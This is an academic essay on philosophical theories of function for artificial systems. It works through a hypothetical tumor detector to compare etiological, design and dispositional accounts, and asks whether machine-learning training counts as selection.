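# What artificial systems are for: etiological, design and dispositional theories of function

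## What does it mean to say that an artificial system is for something?

In philosophy, a thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything else it does. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. People talk the same way about artifacts, the things they make on purpose, which include AI systems. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) sorts AI systems into kinds by their "techno-function", the technical capability that designers build them to have, such as predicting a person's credit risk.

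Philosophers disagree about what makes one effect of a thing its function and another a side effect. This disagreement took on practical importance when Simion and Kelp (2023) argued, in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, that a trustworthy AI system is one that meets the norms of its own proper functioning. If they are right, we have to know what a system is for before we can tell whether it is trustworthy. Four philosophers have published comments on the proposal, and Kelp and Simion have replied.

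A hospital uses a program that detects tumors in medical scans. When given a scan, the program outlines any region it classifies as a tumor. It also heats the processor it runs on and earns its maker money through license sales. All three effects are regular and foreseen by the maker, yet only marking tumors seems to be what the program is for.

### Function, behavior and use

The detector's behavior is everything it does, and its function is some part of that. We can't identify that part by how often it happens, because the processor heats up on every run, while many scans contain no tumor to flag. We also can't identify it by whether the engineers foresaw it, since they may know exactly how much heat to expect. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga gives the similar example of a laptop fan, which regularly makes noise but is there to cool the computer.

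The income is harder to rule out as a function than the heat, because somebody intends it and it may well help to explain why the program exists. So a theory that defines a function as an intended effect, or as an effect that explains a thing's existence, has to specify which intentions or which explanatory effects count.

A thing's function also differs from its use on one occasion. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, point out that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs and that robbers ram cars into storefronts, though chairs are for sitting on and cars are for transport. Makers rely on this difference in the many warranties that exclude improper use. A technician might run the tumor detector for an afternoon because its bright outlines are handy for testing a new monitor. Philosophers call the lasting function "proper" and the passing one "accidental". Ruth Millikan,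 a leading theorist of proper functions, distinguishes having a function from merely functioning as something.

### Other things called functions

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. The detector computes a function that takes a scan *x* and returns a number *f(x)* between 0 and 1, and it flags the scan if the number passes some threshold. The loss and reward functions used in machine learning are also mathematical functions. A loss function assigns a number to the program's errors, and training adjusts the program to reduce that number. A reward function assigns a score that training tries to increase.

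None of these is what the detector is for, and a small calculation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that one scan in a hundred contains a tumor, and that the measure of error is simply the share of scans classified wrongly:

*L(f)* = (scans that *f* classifies wrongly) / (all scans)

A program that never flags anything scores *L* = 0.01, which is close to perfect, but it finds no tumors. In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst mentions a related worry in the literature on artificial virtue, that a reward function set from outside may fail to capture the value behind it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The choice of a loss is still evidence of what the engineers wanted, but the loss is not the same thing as the program's function.

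Functionalism about the mind also causes confusion. It is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, that is, what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. One could accept or reject this view without learning anything about what a tumor detector is for, but the two topics share vocabulary. Ohlhorst calls Simion and Kelp's proposal "functionalist" because it concerns what systems are for. He later discusses the "moral functionalism" of Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, who identify an artificial agent's states by how they depend on inputs, earlier outputs and other states.

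### Copies, kinds and parts

A type is a repeatable pattern, and a token is one instance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Washington quarter, a type whose tokens include each coin in circulation. Version 3 of the tumor detector is a type, and the copy on one hospital's server is a token. A corrupted file can stop that copy from finding tumors while the other copies keep working.

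Types of artifact can be narrow or general. Version 3 of the detector is a narrow type that falls under the general kind "cancer diagnostic AI", along with its competitors' products. Simion and Kelp observe that particular artifacts and particular types of artifact have design plans, but that a general kind has none. If the detector gets its function from the general kind, the design documents for version 3 cannot settle what that function is.

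Retraining makes the question harder, because it changes the program while the name stays the same. Ferrario treats retraining as part of the nature of AI systems and proposes a criterion for when two of them are the same system of a given kind: they must have the same techno-function, the same criteria of trustworthiness must apply to both, and their levels of trustworthiness must be compatible. By this criterion, the detector can remain the same system after retraining changes its internal make-up. But the criterion takes the function as given, so we cannot use it to find out what the function is.

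Systems also have parts and belong to larger systems. The detector is part of a screening service that includes the scanner and the radiologists, and the detector has components such as a step that evens out the brightness of each scan. A part's causal-role function is its contribution to some capacity of the system containing it, a notion that goes back to Robert Cummins (1975). The brightness step's causal-role function is to make tumors easier to separate from healthy tissue, although it does not detect anything itself.

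As Houkes and Vermaas note, it is difficult to single out the right contributions. In winter, the hot processor helps keep the server room warm. If contributing to any capacity of any containing system counts as a function, then heating the room is a function of the detector after all.

### What a system can do, and when it fails

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an apple, which has the ability to float even while it sits in a bowl. Similarly, a copy of the detector that has never received a scan still has the disposition to flag tumors, because it would flag them if someone gave it scans that contained them.

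Beverley and colleagues use physical change to distinguish dispositions from roles. An apple or a program can gain or lose a disposition only if something in it changes physically. A role depends on outside circumstances, so the hospital can appoint the detector "first reader" of all scans by signing a form, without changing anything in the machine. They call a disposition a "capability" only if somebody has an interest in its exercise, and a "function", roughly, only if it reflects why its bearer exists, whether through evolution or design. So an ability that was neither selected nor intended may be a capability, but on their definitions it is not a function. Some philosophers would call it one, and the dispute is about more than words if functions bring norms with them.

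A thing malfunctions when it has a function but fails to work as that function requires. A brick that cannot detect tumors is not malfunctioning, because detecting tumors was never its function. Lynne Rudder Baker's *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* traces the notion to the goals behind technical artifacts. Because people can reach or miss their goals, the contrast between proper performance and malfunction is part of the idea of a technical artifact.

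Hughes (2008), in *An artifact is to use*, defines malfunction as the inability to perform as well as "normal" tokens of the same type. This definition fits the hospital with the corrupted file, but it fits less well when every copy of version 3 misses the same tumors. If "normal" means typical of version 3, then no copy malfunctions. We can say that the copies malfunction only by comparing version 3 with a wider type.

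The standard also refers to normal conditions, the circumstances in which a thing that works properly is supposed to fulfill its function. For Simion and Kelp, a thing functions properly when it works in the way that fulfills its function reliably enough in normal conditions. Working properly is therefore different from succeeding. A detector that misses a tumor because the patient moved and blurred the scan has failed without malfunctioning. A damaged copy that flags every scan is malfunctioning even when it flags one that shows a tumor. Ohlhorst gives another example of abnormal conditions. IBM's Watson, when used to diagnose cancer from clinical data, might give arbitrary outputs if someone fed it black-and-white photographs of the Teletubbies.

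Which conditions are normal depends on where the function comes from. If it comes from past success, the normal conditions are presumably those in which the successes happened, and if it comes from a design, those the designers planned for. When a hospital buys a new model of scanner, the conditions there may be normal by one of these standards but not the other.

### Tests for a theory of function

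In 2003, the philosophers of technology Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes proposed four tests for theories of artifact function, and they restated the tests in a later book. They derived them from ordinary facts about making and using things.

A theory of function should distinguish proper functions from accidental ones by a principle rather than a list. For the detector, it should separate flagging tumors from the technician's use of the monitor one afternoon. It should also allow for malfunction, so that the copy with the corrupted file still counts as a thing for detecting tumors. A theory that assigns functions only to things that perform them fails this second requirement, because the damaged copy would lose its function when it stopped working.

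The support test connects function to physical structure. It requires some support for ascribing a function to an artifact, even when the artifact is broken or has the function only temporarily, so wanting a spreadsheet to detect tumors does not make it a tumor detector. De Ridder (2006) makes the underlying point that artifacts have their functions partly because of their physical and chemical make-up, and *The physical connection* (2006) attributes much the same view to engineers. For a program, the relevant structure includes its code, its learned parameters and the hardware that runs them.

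Finally, a theory should assign new inventions their intuitively correct functions. The first tumor detector had no predecessors and no record of success, but it would be odd to say it was not yet for anything.

How strictly to read the support test is open to argument. Artiga adds a requirement that seems to conflict with it, that a thing can have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to fulfill. Examples include the nazar, an amulet against the evil eye, and a time machine that an inventor claimed to have built in 2013. Similarly, a company might sell a program that it says can detect honesty from chest scans. On this view, the program would be for detecting honesty even though it couldn't do so. The conflict is smaller than it seems because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Houkes and Vermaas allow a capacity that people merely suppose an artifact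 has to count as a possible function, provided that they have a justification for expecting it to work. An artifact based on a reasonable mistake could therefore pass the test, though the honesty program probably couldn't.

It is also unclear whether any theory passes all four tests. Vermaas and Houkes argued that theories based on reproduction, without reference to intentions, fail on new inventions. Beth Preston replied, in *Of marigold beer* (2003), that theories based on intentions, including the one Vermaas and Houkes favor, fail to distinguish proper functions from accidental ones. The technician who tests the monitor also has intentions, and a theory needs a reason to rank the designer's above the technician's. Houkes and Vermaas admit that their choice of tests is somewhat arbitrary, and they invite critics to construct other tests and theories. Failing a test therefore counts against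 a theory, but people can reasonably disagree about how much.

Questions about trust call for a fifth test, which is that a theory should make clear whether a function carries a norm and, if so, what kind. Artiga makes the stronger demand that a function set a standard, so that a computer fan that doesn't cool the computer fails to do what it is supposed to do. An explanation of how the detector's parts turn a scan into an outline contains no such standard. De Ridder writes that this kind of explanation may "pass the normativity buck" to a theory of function.

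A detector that misses tumors is a worse detector in the same sense that a blunt knife is a worse knife. But Simion and Kelp need the much stronger claim that the detector has also failed to meet an obligation.

### Three families of accounts

Etiological accounts base a system's function on its history. A tumor detector is for flagging tumors if past success at flagging them helps explain why programs of its kind exist or persist, for instance because hospitals keep buying programs that have found tumors before.

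On design accounts, a system's function depends on people's intentions. The detector is for flagging tumors because its designers intended it to flag them, whether or not it ever does. In some versions, users' intentions also count.

On dispositional accounts, a system's function depends on what it could do, whether or not anyone selected or intended that capacity. Ohlhorst proposes "counterfactual functions" of this sort and gives the example of an AI system that is very well suited to classifying minerals, although nobody ever thinks of using it that way.

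The three theories will usually give the same answer about a detector that works. Simion and Kelp describe a case where the answers differ, a cancer-diagnosing program whose design leaves it unable to recognize the simplest and most common tumors. The program functions properly on a design account, since it works exactly as the plan specifies. But it malfunctions on an etiological account, since programs of its kind exist today partly because they recognize tumors, and this one cannot recognize the ordinary ones.

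The answer is less definite on a dispositional account. The program may be well suited to finding rare tumors, and that could count as its function. Ohlhorst links counterfactual functions to the view that an agent's excellence depends on the capacities it has. On this view, we would not expect a color-blind person to be skilled at matching color palettes. By that reasoning, the missed tumors look more like a limit of the program than a fault in it.

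A hospital that bought the program would have a different complaint depending on which account is correct. If design determines the program's function, the hospital has a sound copy of a badly planned product, and its complaint is about the plan. If history determines the function, the program itself is defective, even though all its code runs as written.

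## Can a history of success give an artificial system its function?

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright published a definition of function that takes up two lines, and many etiological accounts since then have tried to repair it. On his analysis, X has the function Z if:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z results from X's being there.

The tumor detector's flags meet both conditions. The program is on the hospital's server because it flags tumors, and the flags appear because the program is there. The heat it produces meets only (b), since the heat results from the program's presence but doesn't explain why the program is there.

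Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, attributes the brevity of this definition to a change in how philosophers understood explanation. Carl Hempel and others had wanted a functional explanation of the heart to show that the existence of hearts follows from a law and other premises. Nobody could make the inference work, because a need for circulating blood doesn't guarantee a heart. For Wright, an explanation only has to rule out some alternatives or make them less likely. The detector's ability to find tumors can therefore explain why the hospital runs this program rather than a rival, even if nobody could have predicted that it would exist.

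Condition (a) also separates functions from accidental benefits. Suppose medical students learn some anatomy from the detector's outlines. That benefit is accidental as long as it plays no part in why the program is there.

### Leaking hoses and lines of copies

Things with no function can also meet Wright's conditions. Boorse, in *Wright on functions*, describes a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine gas but passes out from the fumes before he can fix it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there. By Wright's definition, the break's function is to let out gas. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's examples, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The current would wash the small rock away if it weren't supporting the larger one, so Wright's definition also gives the small rock the function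 of supporting the larger one.

Ruth Millikan's answer, in a book of 1984, was to limit functions to things with the right ancestors. Nobody copied the break in the hose from earlier breaks. Leaving out many refinements, an item has what she calls a direct proper function Z if it meets four conditions:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy.
2. The earlier items did Z, partly because of features that the item has through copying.
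3. Their doing Z helps to explain why the copying went on, and therefore why the item exists.
4. Items with these features did better than actual rivals without them, and they did so because the features cause Z.

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) explains that without something like the fourth condition, every stage of a repeating cycle would qualify. Clouds bring rain, the rain fills lakes, and water from the lakes forms new clouds. But clouds aren't for making rain, since no rival kind of cloud lost out to the rainy ones.

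The fourth condition also excludes heating the processor as a function of the detector. Hospitals that choose a program because it finds tumors also get one that heats processors, but the rival programs heat processors too, so the heat gave the chosen program no advantage.

Karen Neander (1991) likewise identified a trait's function with the effect for which natural selection favored it. Critics objected that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that this objection applies only to an analysis of the concept of function. She offers a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H₂O, and people could recognize water long before they knew its chemistry. Neander took on the harder task of defending the account as conceptual analysis.

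Millikan's account is also historical in a way that Wright's is not. Wright denied that "because X does Z" amounts to a claim about what things like X did in the past. Millikan objects that he never explained how a truth about the present could cause something else in the present. Her account avoids this problem because the successes of earlier copies come before the item whose existence they explain.

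However, the requirement of copying makes the theory less general. Godfrey-Smith mentions Fred Dretske's theory of learning, in which a state in an animal's brain comes to control a movement because it indicates some condition in the world. This explains why the state has its job, as Wright requires, but it is hard to find ancestors of the state that got the job for the same reason. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses Justin Garson's more liberal theory, which also counts selection in which some members of a population merely outlast others.

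The difference between Millikan's and Garson's accounts could matter for software. Suppose a hospital writes five detectors, tries them for a year and deletes all but the best. The remaining detector isn't a copy of anything that succeeded earlier, so it has no direct function on Millikan's account, but it seems to have one on Garson's.

### How much of the history counts

Biologists often distinguish how a trait evolved from what its function is. If a trait's function is whatever effect explains its existence, these seem to be the same question. Godfrey-Smith answers that the effects that first established a trait may differ from those that maintain it now. In a 1994 paper, he developed the view that a trait's functions are the effects that have maintained it through recent selection.

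Suppose hospitals first bought the detector because it sharpened blurry scans. Better scanners have since made the sharpening pointless, and hospitals now renew their licenses because the detector flags tumors. Sharpening is still one of its functions if its whole history counts, but the detector has lost that function if only recent history counts. The second answer seems better, though "recent" is vague, and a product whose buyers changed their minds last month would be a borderline case.

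An effect can be useful throughout the recent past and still fail to be a function. Godfrey-Smith uses an example from the biologist Richard Levins, in which fruit flies that develop in the heat become smaller adults. Small flies dry out more easily. In one Middle Eastern population this does no harm, because the hot places are also humid. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same mechanism makes the flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that the mechanism is for adjusting size to humidity even in the Middle Eastern population, because it follows inevitably from the flies' metabolism.

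The same reasoning applies to a feature that all competing programs share. If every tumor detector on the market gives each scan a score, and hospitals use the scores to decide which patients to call first, no buyer can have picked one product over another for having scores. On Millikan's fourth condition, ordering the waiting list is then a lucky benefit of the scores, not their function, however much hospitals rely on it. It could become a function later if a rival without scores lost sales for that reason.

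### Derived functions

A direct function requires ancestors, and new devices may have none. Millikan explains the functions of such devices as *derived* proper functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. Her standard example is the chameleon, and the derivation has four steps.

The mechanism that rearranges pigment in a chameleon's skin has a direct function because it helped the animal's ancestors to hide. This function is *relational*, since the mechanism is for producing a color that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism therefore has an *adapted* function, which is to produce green. The green coloring itself gets a derived function, which is to hide the chameleon, because the mechanism hides the chameleon by turning its skin green.

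The third step allows for novelty. If somebody puts the chameleon on a surface of a color that no chameleon has ever matched, the mechanism has the function of producing that color anyway. (Terminology varies a little. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* applies the word "derived" to the mechanism's own function of matching the background at a particular place and time.)

Roloff turns the idea into a definition. Put in simpler terms, a product D of a device P has the derived function F if:

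1. P has the function of producing something like D and also the function F;
2. P performs F by first producing D; and
3. P produced D in something close to the normal way.

The second condition limits what a product can inherit. Even if the chameleon's skin also keeps out germs, that isn't a function of the green coloring, because the skin doesn't do it by turning green. Roloff also discusses the dances bees use to direct each other to nectar. The mechanism behind the dances has the functions of producing a dance that corresponds to the location of some nectar, sending other bees there, and bringing in the nectar. A particular dance can therefore be for sending bees southeast, even if no bee has danced for that spot before.

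Artifacts get their derived functions through human intentions. On Millikan's theory, an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. When an engineer who intends to have tumors marked on scans writes a program to do it, the program gets the derived function of marking tumors. It has this function as soon as the engineer finishes it.

This also gives us a reason to rank the designer's intention above that of the technician who used the detector's outlines to test a monitor. The designer's intention produced the program, while the technician's produced only an afternoon's activity, so testing the monitor was the purpose of that activity and not of the program.

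Garson finds this part of the theory inelegant because, in his view, Millikan first excludes things without ancestors and then uses a second kind of function to let them back in. Roloff replies that derived functions merely redescribe relational ones, and that relational functions are ordinary direct functions that any such theory must accept. Roloff's reply is convincing for chameleons, since it would be odd to say that the skin has the function of matching the background but that its present color has no function.

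On this reply, a new tumor detector's function still depends on what somebody meant it to do, just as it does on a design account. The history of success behind its derived function is a history of human intentions, and it includes no success at detecting tumors.

### Hearts, knives and tumor detectors

With most artifacts we don't need derived functions, because people copy designs that have worked. Simion and Kelp explain the etiological functions of artifacts by comparing hearts with knives. Hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, this benefited the ancestors, and the benefit helps to explain why there are still hearts. Similarly, earlier knives cut things, this benefited the people who used them, and the benefit helps to explain why there are still knives. A knife therefore has an etiological function in addition to the function its designer gave it. Their definition of an e-function has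 three parts:

- earlier tokens of the type had the effect;
- the effect was beneficial; and
- this helps to explain why the type continues to exist.

The first copies of the tumor detector found tumors that radiologists had missed. Patients got earlier treatment, hospitals renewed their licenses, and the company installed more copies. A competitor read about the results and built a similar product.

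Each link in such a story is an empirical claim that might be false. If hospitals get the detector free with a new scanner and never check its results, finding tumors may do nothing to explain why the program survives. For the story to hold, finding tumors has to make some difference to the program's survival, but it doesn't have to be the whole explanation. As Millikan notes in defending the idea that a trait's effects help to explain its presence, nothing has a single cause. A low price or good marketing can also contribute.

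The condition of benefit, which Wright's definition lacks, deals with some awkward cases. A chain letter that threatens bad luck survives because it frightens people into copying it. It comes from a line of copies, and frightening letters presumably do better than mild ones, so Millikan's conditions seem to give it the function of frightening people. Simion and Kelp can deny that it has this function, because the fright benefits nobody. Godfrey-Smith's 1994 paper has a comparable restriction for biology, where some genes spread even though they harm the organism that carries them. He requires the selected trait to contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it.

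An artifact has no obvious larger system whose benefit counts in determining its function. Suppose an app survives because its users find it hard to stop using. They regret this, but its maker profits. The app is for keeping people hooked if the maker's benefit is enough, but not if the users have to benefit. Simion and Kelp's examples don't settle which benefit matters, because the people who use knives also benefit from them.

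The detector's license income raises the same difficulty, since it benefits the company and helps keep the program on sale. An etiological theorist can accept earning income as a function. Millikan holds that a biological trait typically has a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, and that no single one is *the* function. The detector's functions could likewise be flagging tumors, thereby helping radiologists, and thereby earning money. Producing heat would still not be a function, because it plays no part in the series. But anyone who thinks the income is a mere side effect will need a narrower condition of benefit.

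History also helps to define normal conditions. A desk lamp has a disposition to light up, but it won't do so underwater or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and it would be circular to define normal conditions as those in which the lamp works properly. Millikan concludes that, for mice, we have to look at the conditions in which they have actually lived and in which their dispositions helped them to survive. She rejects average conditions because if somebody threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and Amos's main disposition under "normal conditions" would be to explode. She also rejects the best conditions, since the best world for Amos has no cats.

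### The first prototype

The first tumor detector had no earlier successes. Simion and Kelp can say that it had only a design function, since they hold that artifacts start with design functions and often acquire etiological functions later. Millikan can say that it had a derived function.

Beth Preston, a philosopher who works on artifacts, takes the stricter view that an artifact's proper function comes from a history of reproduction, so a novel prototype has no proper function yet. The prototype can still play a role in a larger system, but the technician's monitor test shows that almost anything can. Millikan lists a 1998 paper by Preston among the works that overlook or misunderstand derived functions. But someone who wants to explain artifact functions without giving intentions a special role could understand derived functions and still want to avoid them.

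The engineers would certainly say that their prototype was for finding tumors, which seems to count against Preston's answer. She could reply that they are describing their hopes for it, perhaps without realizing it. Calling it a tumor detector would then be premature, like calling an unpublished manuscript a bestseller.

Millikan's definition also has the odd result that a prototype never acquires the direct etiological function that its copies have. Suppose the prototype finds many tumors and the company makes a thousand copies. The copies have ancestors that succeeded, but the prototype doesn't, because it isn't a copy of anything. Simion and Kelp avoid this result by referring to the type. Once the success of early tokens helps to explain why the type still exists, every token of the type can have the function, including the original.

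### Inventions that never worked

A history of success can give a function even to a broken copy of a working product. A deaf ear is still for hearing because it comes from a line of ears that could hear. Likewise, the hospital's corrupted copy of the detector is still for flagging tumors because it comes from a detector that could flag them. The difficult cases are types of artifact that have never worked.

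Millikan points out that a can opener built on an entirely new principle may still be a can opener even if it doesn't open cans. It has no ancestors, so its function must be a derived one. Her theory allows this because the third condition on derived functions is lenient. A faulty device still has its intended function if the intention produced it in a way close enough to how intentions normally produce things. Millikan accepts that a partial failure of the producer leads to borderline cases. If a competent engineer's first tumor detector doesn't work, it is presumably still a tumor detector, but there may be no definite answer for a box that somebody wired up at random while hoping to find tumors.

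Simion and Kelp's simpler reply is that a "Museum of Failed Inventions" would be full of things with design functions, which don't require any success. This result is sensible, but it relies on a different theory of function to account for the failed inventions.

A product that sells well but doesn't work is a harder case. Suppose that employers spend ten years buying the program whose maker says it can detect honesty from chest scans, and that competitors copy it. The program has never detected honesty, so detecting honesty can't be its etiological function. It sells because it makes employers feel confident about whom they hire. If false confidence counts as a benefit, producing that confidence is the program's etiological function, and the program performs it very well. If it doesn't count, the program may have no etiological function except to earn money for its maker.

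This result is useful for explaining why the product survives. But it is strange as an account of how the product should work, because it implies that a more accurate version would be malfunctioning if it undermined the employers' confidence. Derived functions help by giving the program a second function, detecting honesty, which it fails to perform. An employer who sued the company would probably be complaining about that failure.

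### A duplicate with no history

If functions come from history, two things that are exactly alike can have different functions. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into a perfect physical replica of him, the Swampman. Millikan discusses a similar accidental double. The thing in the double's chest pumps blood just as your heart does, but it is neither a copy of earlier hearts nor the product of anything with a function. On her account, pumping blood is therefore not its function, which many people find absurd.

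Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold. The heart has the outward marks of a thing with a purpose, and these marks are reliable because nothing so complex has ever come about without the right history. Turning litmus paper red is likewise a reliable sign of an acid, but it isn't what makes something an acid.

The comparison with fool's gold is weaker than it looks. Fool's gold differs from gold in its chemistry, so examining a sample can tell them apart, but no examination of the double would reveal any difference. The comparison assumes what the critic denies, that history matters to function in the way chemistry matters to being gold.

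Millikan's better argument concerns failure. If a thing's function depends only on what it can do now, it is hard to see how a diseased heart that cannot pump could still be for pumping. The heart's descent from working hearts explains this, but its similarity to them doesn't, since a piece of driftwood that looks just like an oar isn't a defective oar. By the same reasoning, she says, no part of the accidental double could be defective, because no part of it is supposed to do anything.

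Accidents of this kind won't happen to software in practice. A file of 1,000 random bits has a 1 in 2^1000 chance, or about 1 in 10^301, of matching a given file of the same length. Ordinary duplicates of a program are copies, so they share its history. A more realistic case would be a second company that runs the same training code on the same data and ends up with exactly the same parameters. It copied the training method rather than the finished program, and the method was copied because it had worked. It seems reasonable to count this as a line of copies.

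An engineer with full access to the detector's code and parameters could learn everything it can do. On an etiological account, though, the engineer would also have to find out where the program came from to learn what it is for.

### Whose history?

Each copy of the detector belongs to several kinds at once, and these kinds have different histories. Ferrario describes AI systems as falling into nested kinds, depending on how finely we specify the techno-function. A broad kind might include every system that predicts some output from a certain sort of data. A narrower kind might include only those that do so with a neural network of a particular size. Ferrario leaves the choice of level open, saying it can depend on theoretical or practical considerations.

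The choice matters a great deal for an etiological theory. Suppose the company releases version 3 of its detector, and every copy misses the most common tumors.

| Kind whose history counts | Version 3 on its first day | Copies that miss common tumors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tumor detectors in general | Already for finding tumors, common ones included | All malfunction |
| The company's own product line | For whatever kept versions 1 and 2 in use | Malfunction only if finding common tumors helped keep those versions in use |
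| One exact set of parameters | No etiological function yet | No etiological malfunction |

Simion and Kelp's verdict that the badly designed cancer program malfunctions depends on the first row. On the last row's account, each retraining would remove the program's etiological function, and the new version would have to acquire another.

A theory of identity would be useful here if it could show which row is correct. Ferrario describes a fracture detector that a company sells to two hospitals on the same day. One hospital retrains its copy often, with varied and carefully chosen data. The other retrains less often, with poorer data and weak checks, and its copy falls behind. By Ferrario's criterion, the two copies are no longer the same system, and the second hospital no longer has the system it bought.

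But a thing can have an etiological function without being identical to its ancestors. A child's heart is a different heart from its mother's, and it is still for pumping blood because it descends from hearts that pumped. Likewise, the neglected fracture detector can be a new system by Ferrario's criterion and still descend from the old one. If it does, it can inherit the function of finding fractures and can malfunction by missing them. Whether a retrained version inherits the function therefore depends on whether it keeps enough of the features that made the old one successful.

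Ferrario's kinds are also limited for this purpose because they depend on techno-functions, which come from the designers' intentions. If we sort programs by what their designers intended and then look at the history of each group, the functions we assign depend partly on intention. The label "cancer diagnostic AI" has the same defect, since a company can apply it to a program that copies only the goal of successful detectors.

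Millikan's fourth condition offers the most natural way to choose without relying on labels. Selection requires competition, so the relevant history should be that of a group in which some members found tumors better than others and lasted longer as a result. If hospitals compare products from different companies, the products compete. If the company trains ten versions and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms, sets of parameters also compete. Training may add another level, if it is a kind of selection at all.

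Ferrario also treats the trained model as one part of the AI system, along with the hardware and interfaces, and a part can have its own history. A product might beat its rivals because its screens are easier to read, even though its model is no better than theirs.

One copy of the detector can therefore have several etiological functions from several histories, and these functions may conflict. Suppose the company kept version 3 because it raises few false alarms, while hospitals keep buying tumor detectors because they catch tumors. A copy that doesn't flag a doubtful shadow may be doing what the company kept its parameters for, but failing to do what hospitals buy tumor detectors for. To decide which failure matters, we would need a reason to give one history more authority than the other, and the histories don't provide one.

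## Does machine learning select for functions?

A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers that make a modern tumor detector work, by repeatedly changing a network in response to its errors. If this counts as selection, the detector has a history of success before any hospital buys it, and so do parts of it that no engineer planned. The definition of function in the encyclopedia article *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* could cover training, because it allows for selection by processes similar to natural selection, but it is difficult to say how similar they have to be.

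### How errors change the weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and before training the weights do nothing useful. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe how training turns such a network into SmartCredit, an imaginary credit-scoring program. The programmers have millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor. The network reads a case and produces its own score. The training algorithm then measures the gap between the two scores and slightly adjusts the weights in ways that would have narrowed it. With different training data, the same network could have ended up guessing people's favorite movies.

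Suppose a tumor detector has a single weight, *w*, which it multiplies by *x*, a measure of how rough the tissue looks. It should output 1 when there is a tumor.

1. A scan with *x* = 2 comes in while *w* = 0.2, so the output is 0.4.
2. The radiologist's label is 1, so the squared error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.
3. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2(*wx* − 1)*x* = −2.4. It is negative, so a larger *w* would reduce the error.
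4. Training moves *w* a short way against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 0.2 + 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.32.

On the same scan, the output is now 0.64 and the error is about 0.13. This procedure is called gradient descent, and in real networks it adjusts millions or billions of weights at once. Because *x* is a factor in the slope, a scan with no roughness would have left *w* unchanged. So *w* grew because roughness occurred with the label "tumor", and an etiological theory requires this kind of explanation.

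### One network and no rivals

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection, because arrangements of weights that reduce error tend to persist, as do traits that raise an animal's fitness. They conclude that the function of an arrangement of weights is fixed by its role in minimizing the loss. Mutations are random, they note, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this difference doesn't matter, since both processes have a clear goal and allow a contrast between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

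They seem to be right about randomness, which none of the etiological accounts requires. But Millikan's account requires actual rivals, and gradient descent has none. There is only one network at a time, and each step overwrites it. The gradient shows how slightly different networks would have scored, but nobody builds those networks.

On Justin Garson's "generalized selected effects" theory, a thing's function is an effect that contributed to its differential reproduction, or merely its differential retention, within a population, so a thing can have a function without being copied. The population requirement excludes cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones. Garson denies that the rocks form a population in the relevant sense, because how long one rock lasts doesn't affect the others.

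The weights in a single network might form a population, though the network itself isn't one. Suppose one weight responds to rough texture and another to some second clue. If the second weight grows first, the remaining error shrinks, and since the error is a factor in the slope, the texture weight now gets smaller updates. One weight grows at the other's expense, which is the sort of interaction Garson asks for. However, the losing weight stays small rather than disappearing. The case for differential retention is better when engineers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, as they often do, because then only the weights that keep reducing the error stay large. So on Garson's theory, a setting in the training code might determine whether a detector's parts have functions, which is hard to believe.

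Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory avoids this problem. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, explains that such theories also count historical processes that stabilize a behavior, including learning from feedback, as sources of functions. For example, a child practicing free throws keeps the movement that gets the ball in, and this requires no selection among competing arms. Gradient descent is clearly a process of this kind.

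Developers also select in the ordinary sense. During training they save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and may test ten and keep the best. Hospitals then choose among the products on the market.

| Process | Millikan | Garson | Shea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent on one network | No direct function, since the rivals are merely possible | Only if the network's parts form a population | Yes |
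| Keeping the best of ten checkpoints | Yes for copies made from the winner, but not for the winner itself | Yes | Probably, if test scores count as feedback |
| Hospitals choosing among products | Yes, for later copies | Yes | Yes |

Selection among whole networks, which is all the lower rows offer a strict theorist who ignores gradient descent, explains very little about the networks' insides. If the ten checkpoints all respond to texture in the same way and differ only in how many false alarms they raise, choosing among them can't explain why the texture weights are there, but gradient descent does. Anyone who wants to attribute etiological functions to a network's internal parts therefore needs something like Shea's theory.

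### States that carry information

Philosophers have discussed training mostly to ask whether anything inside a language model is about the world. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states can refer to things like tumors, or only to patterns in sentences about tumors. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for reference. The state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

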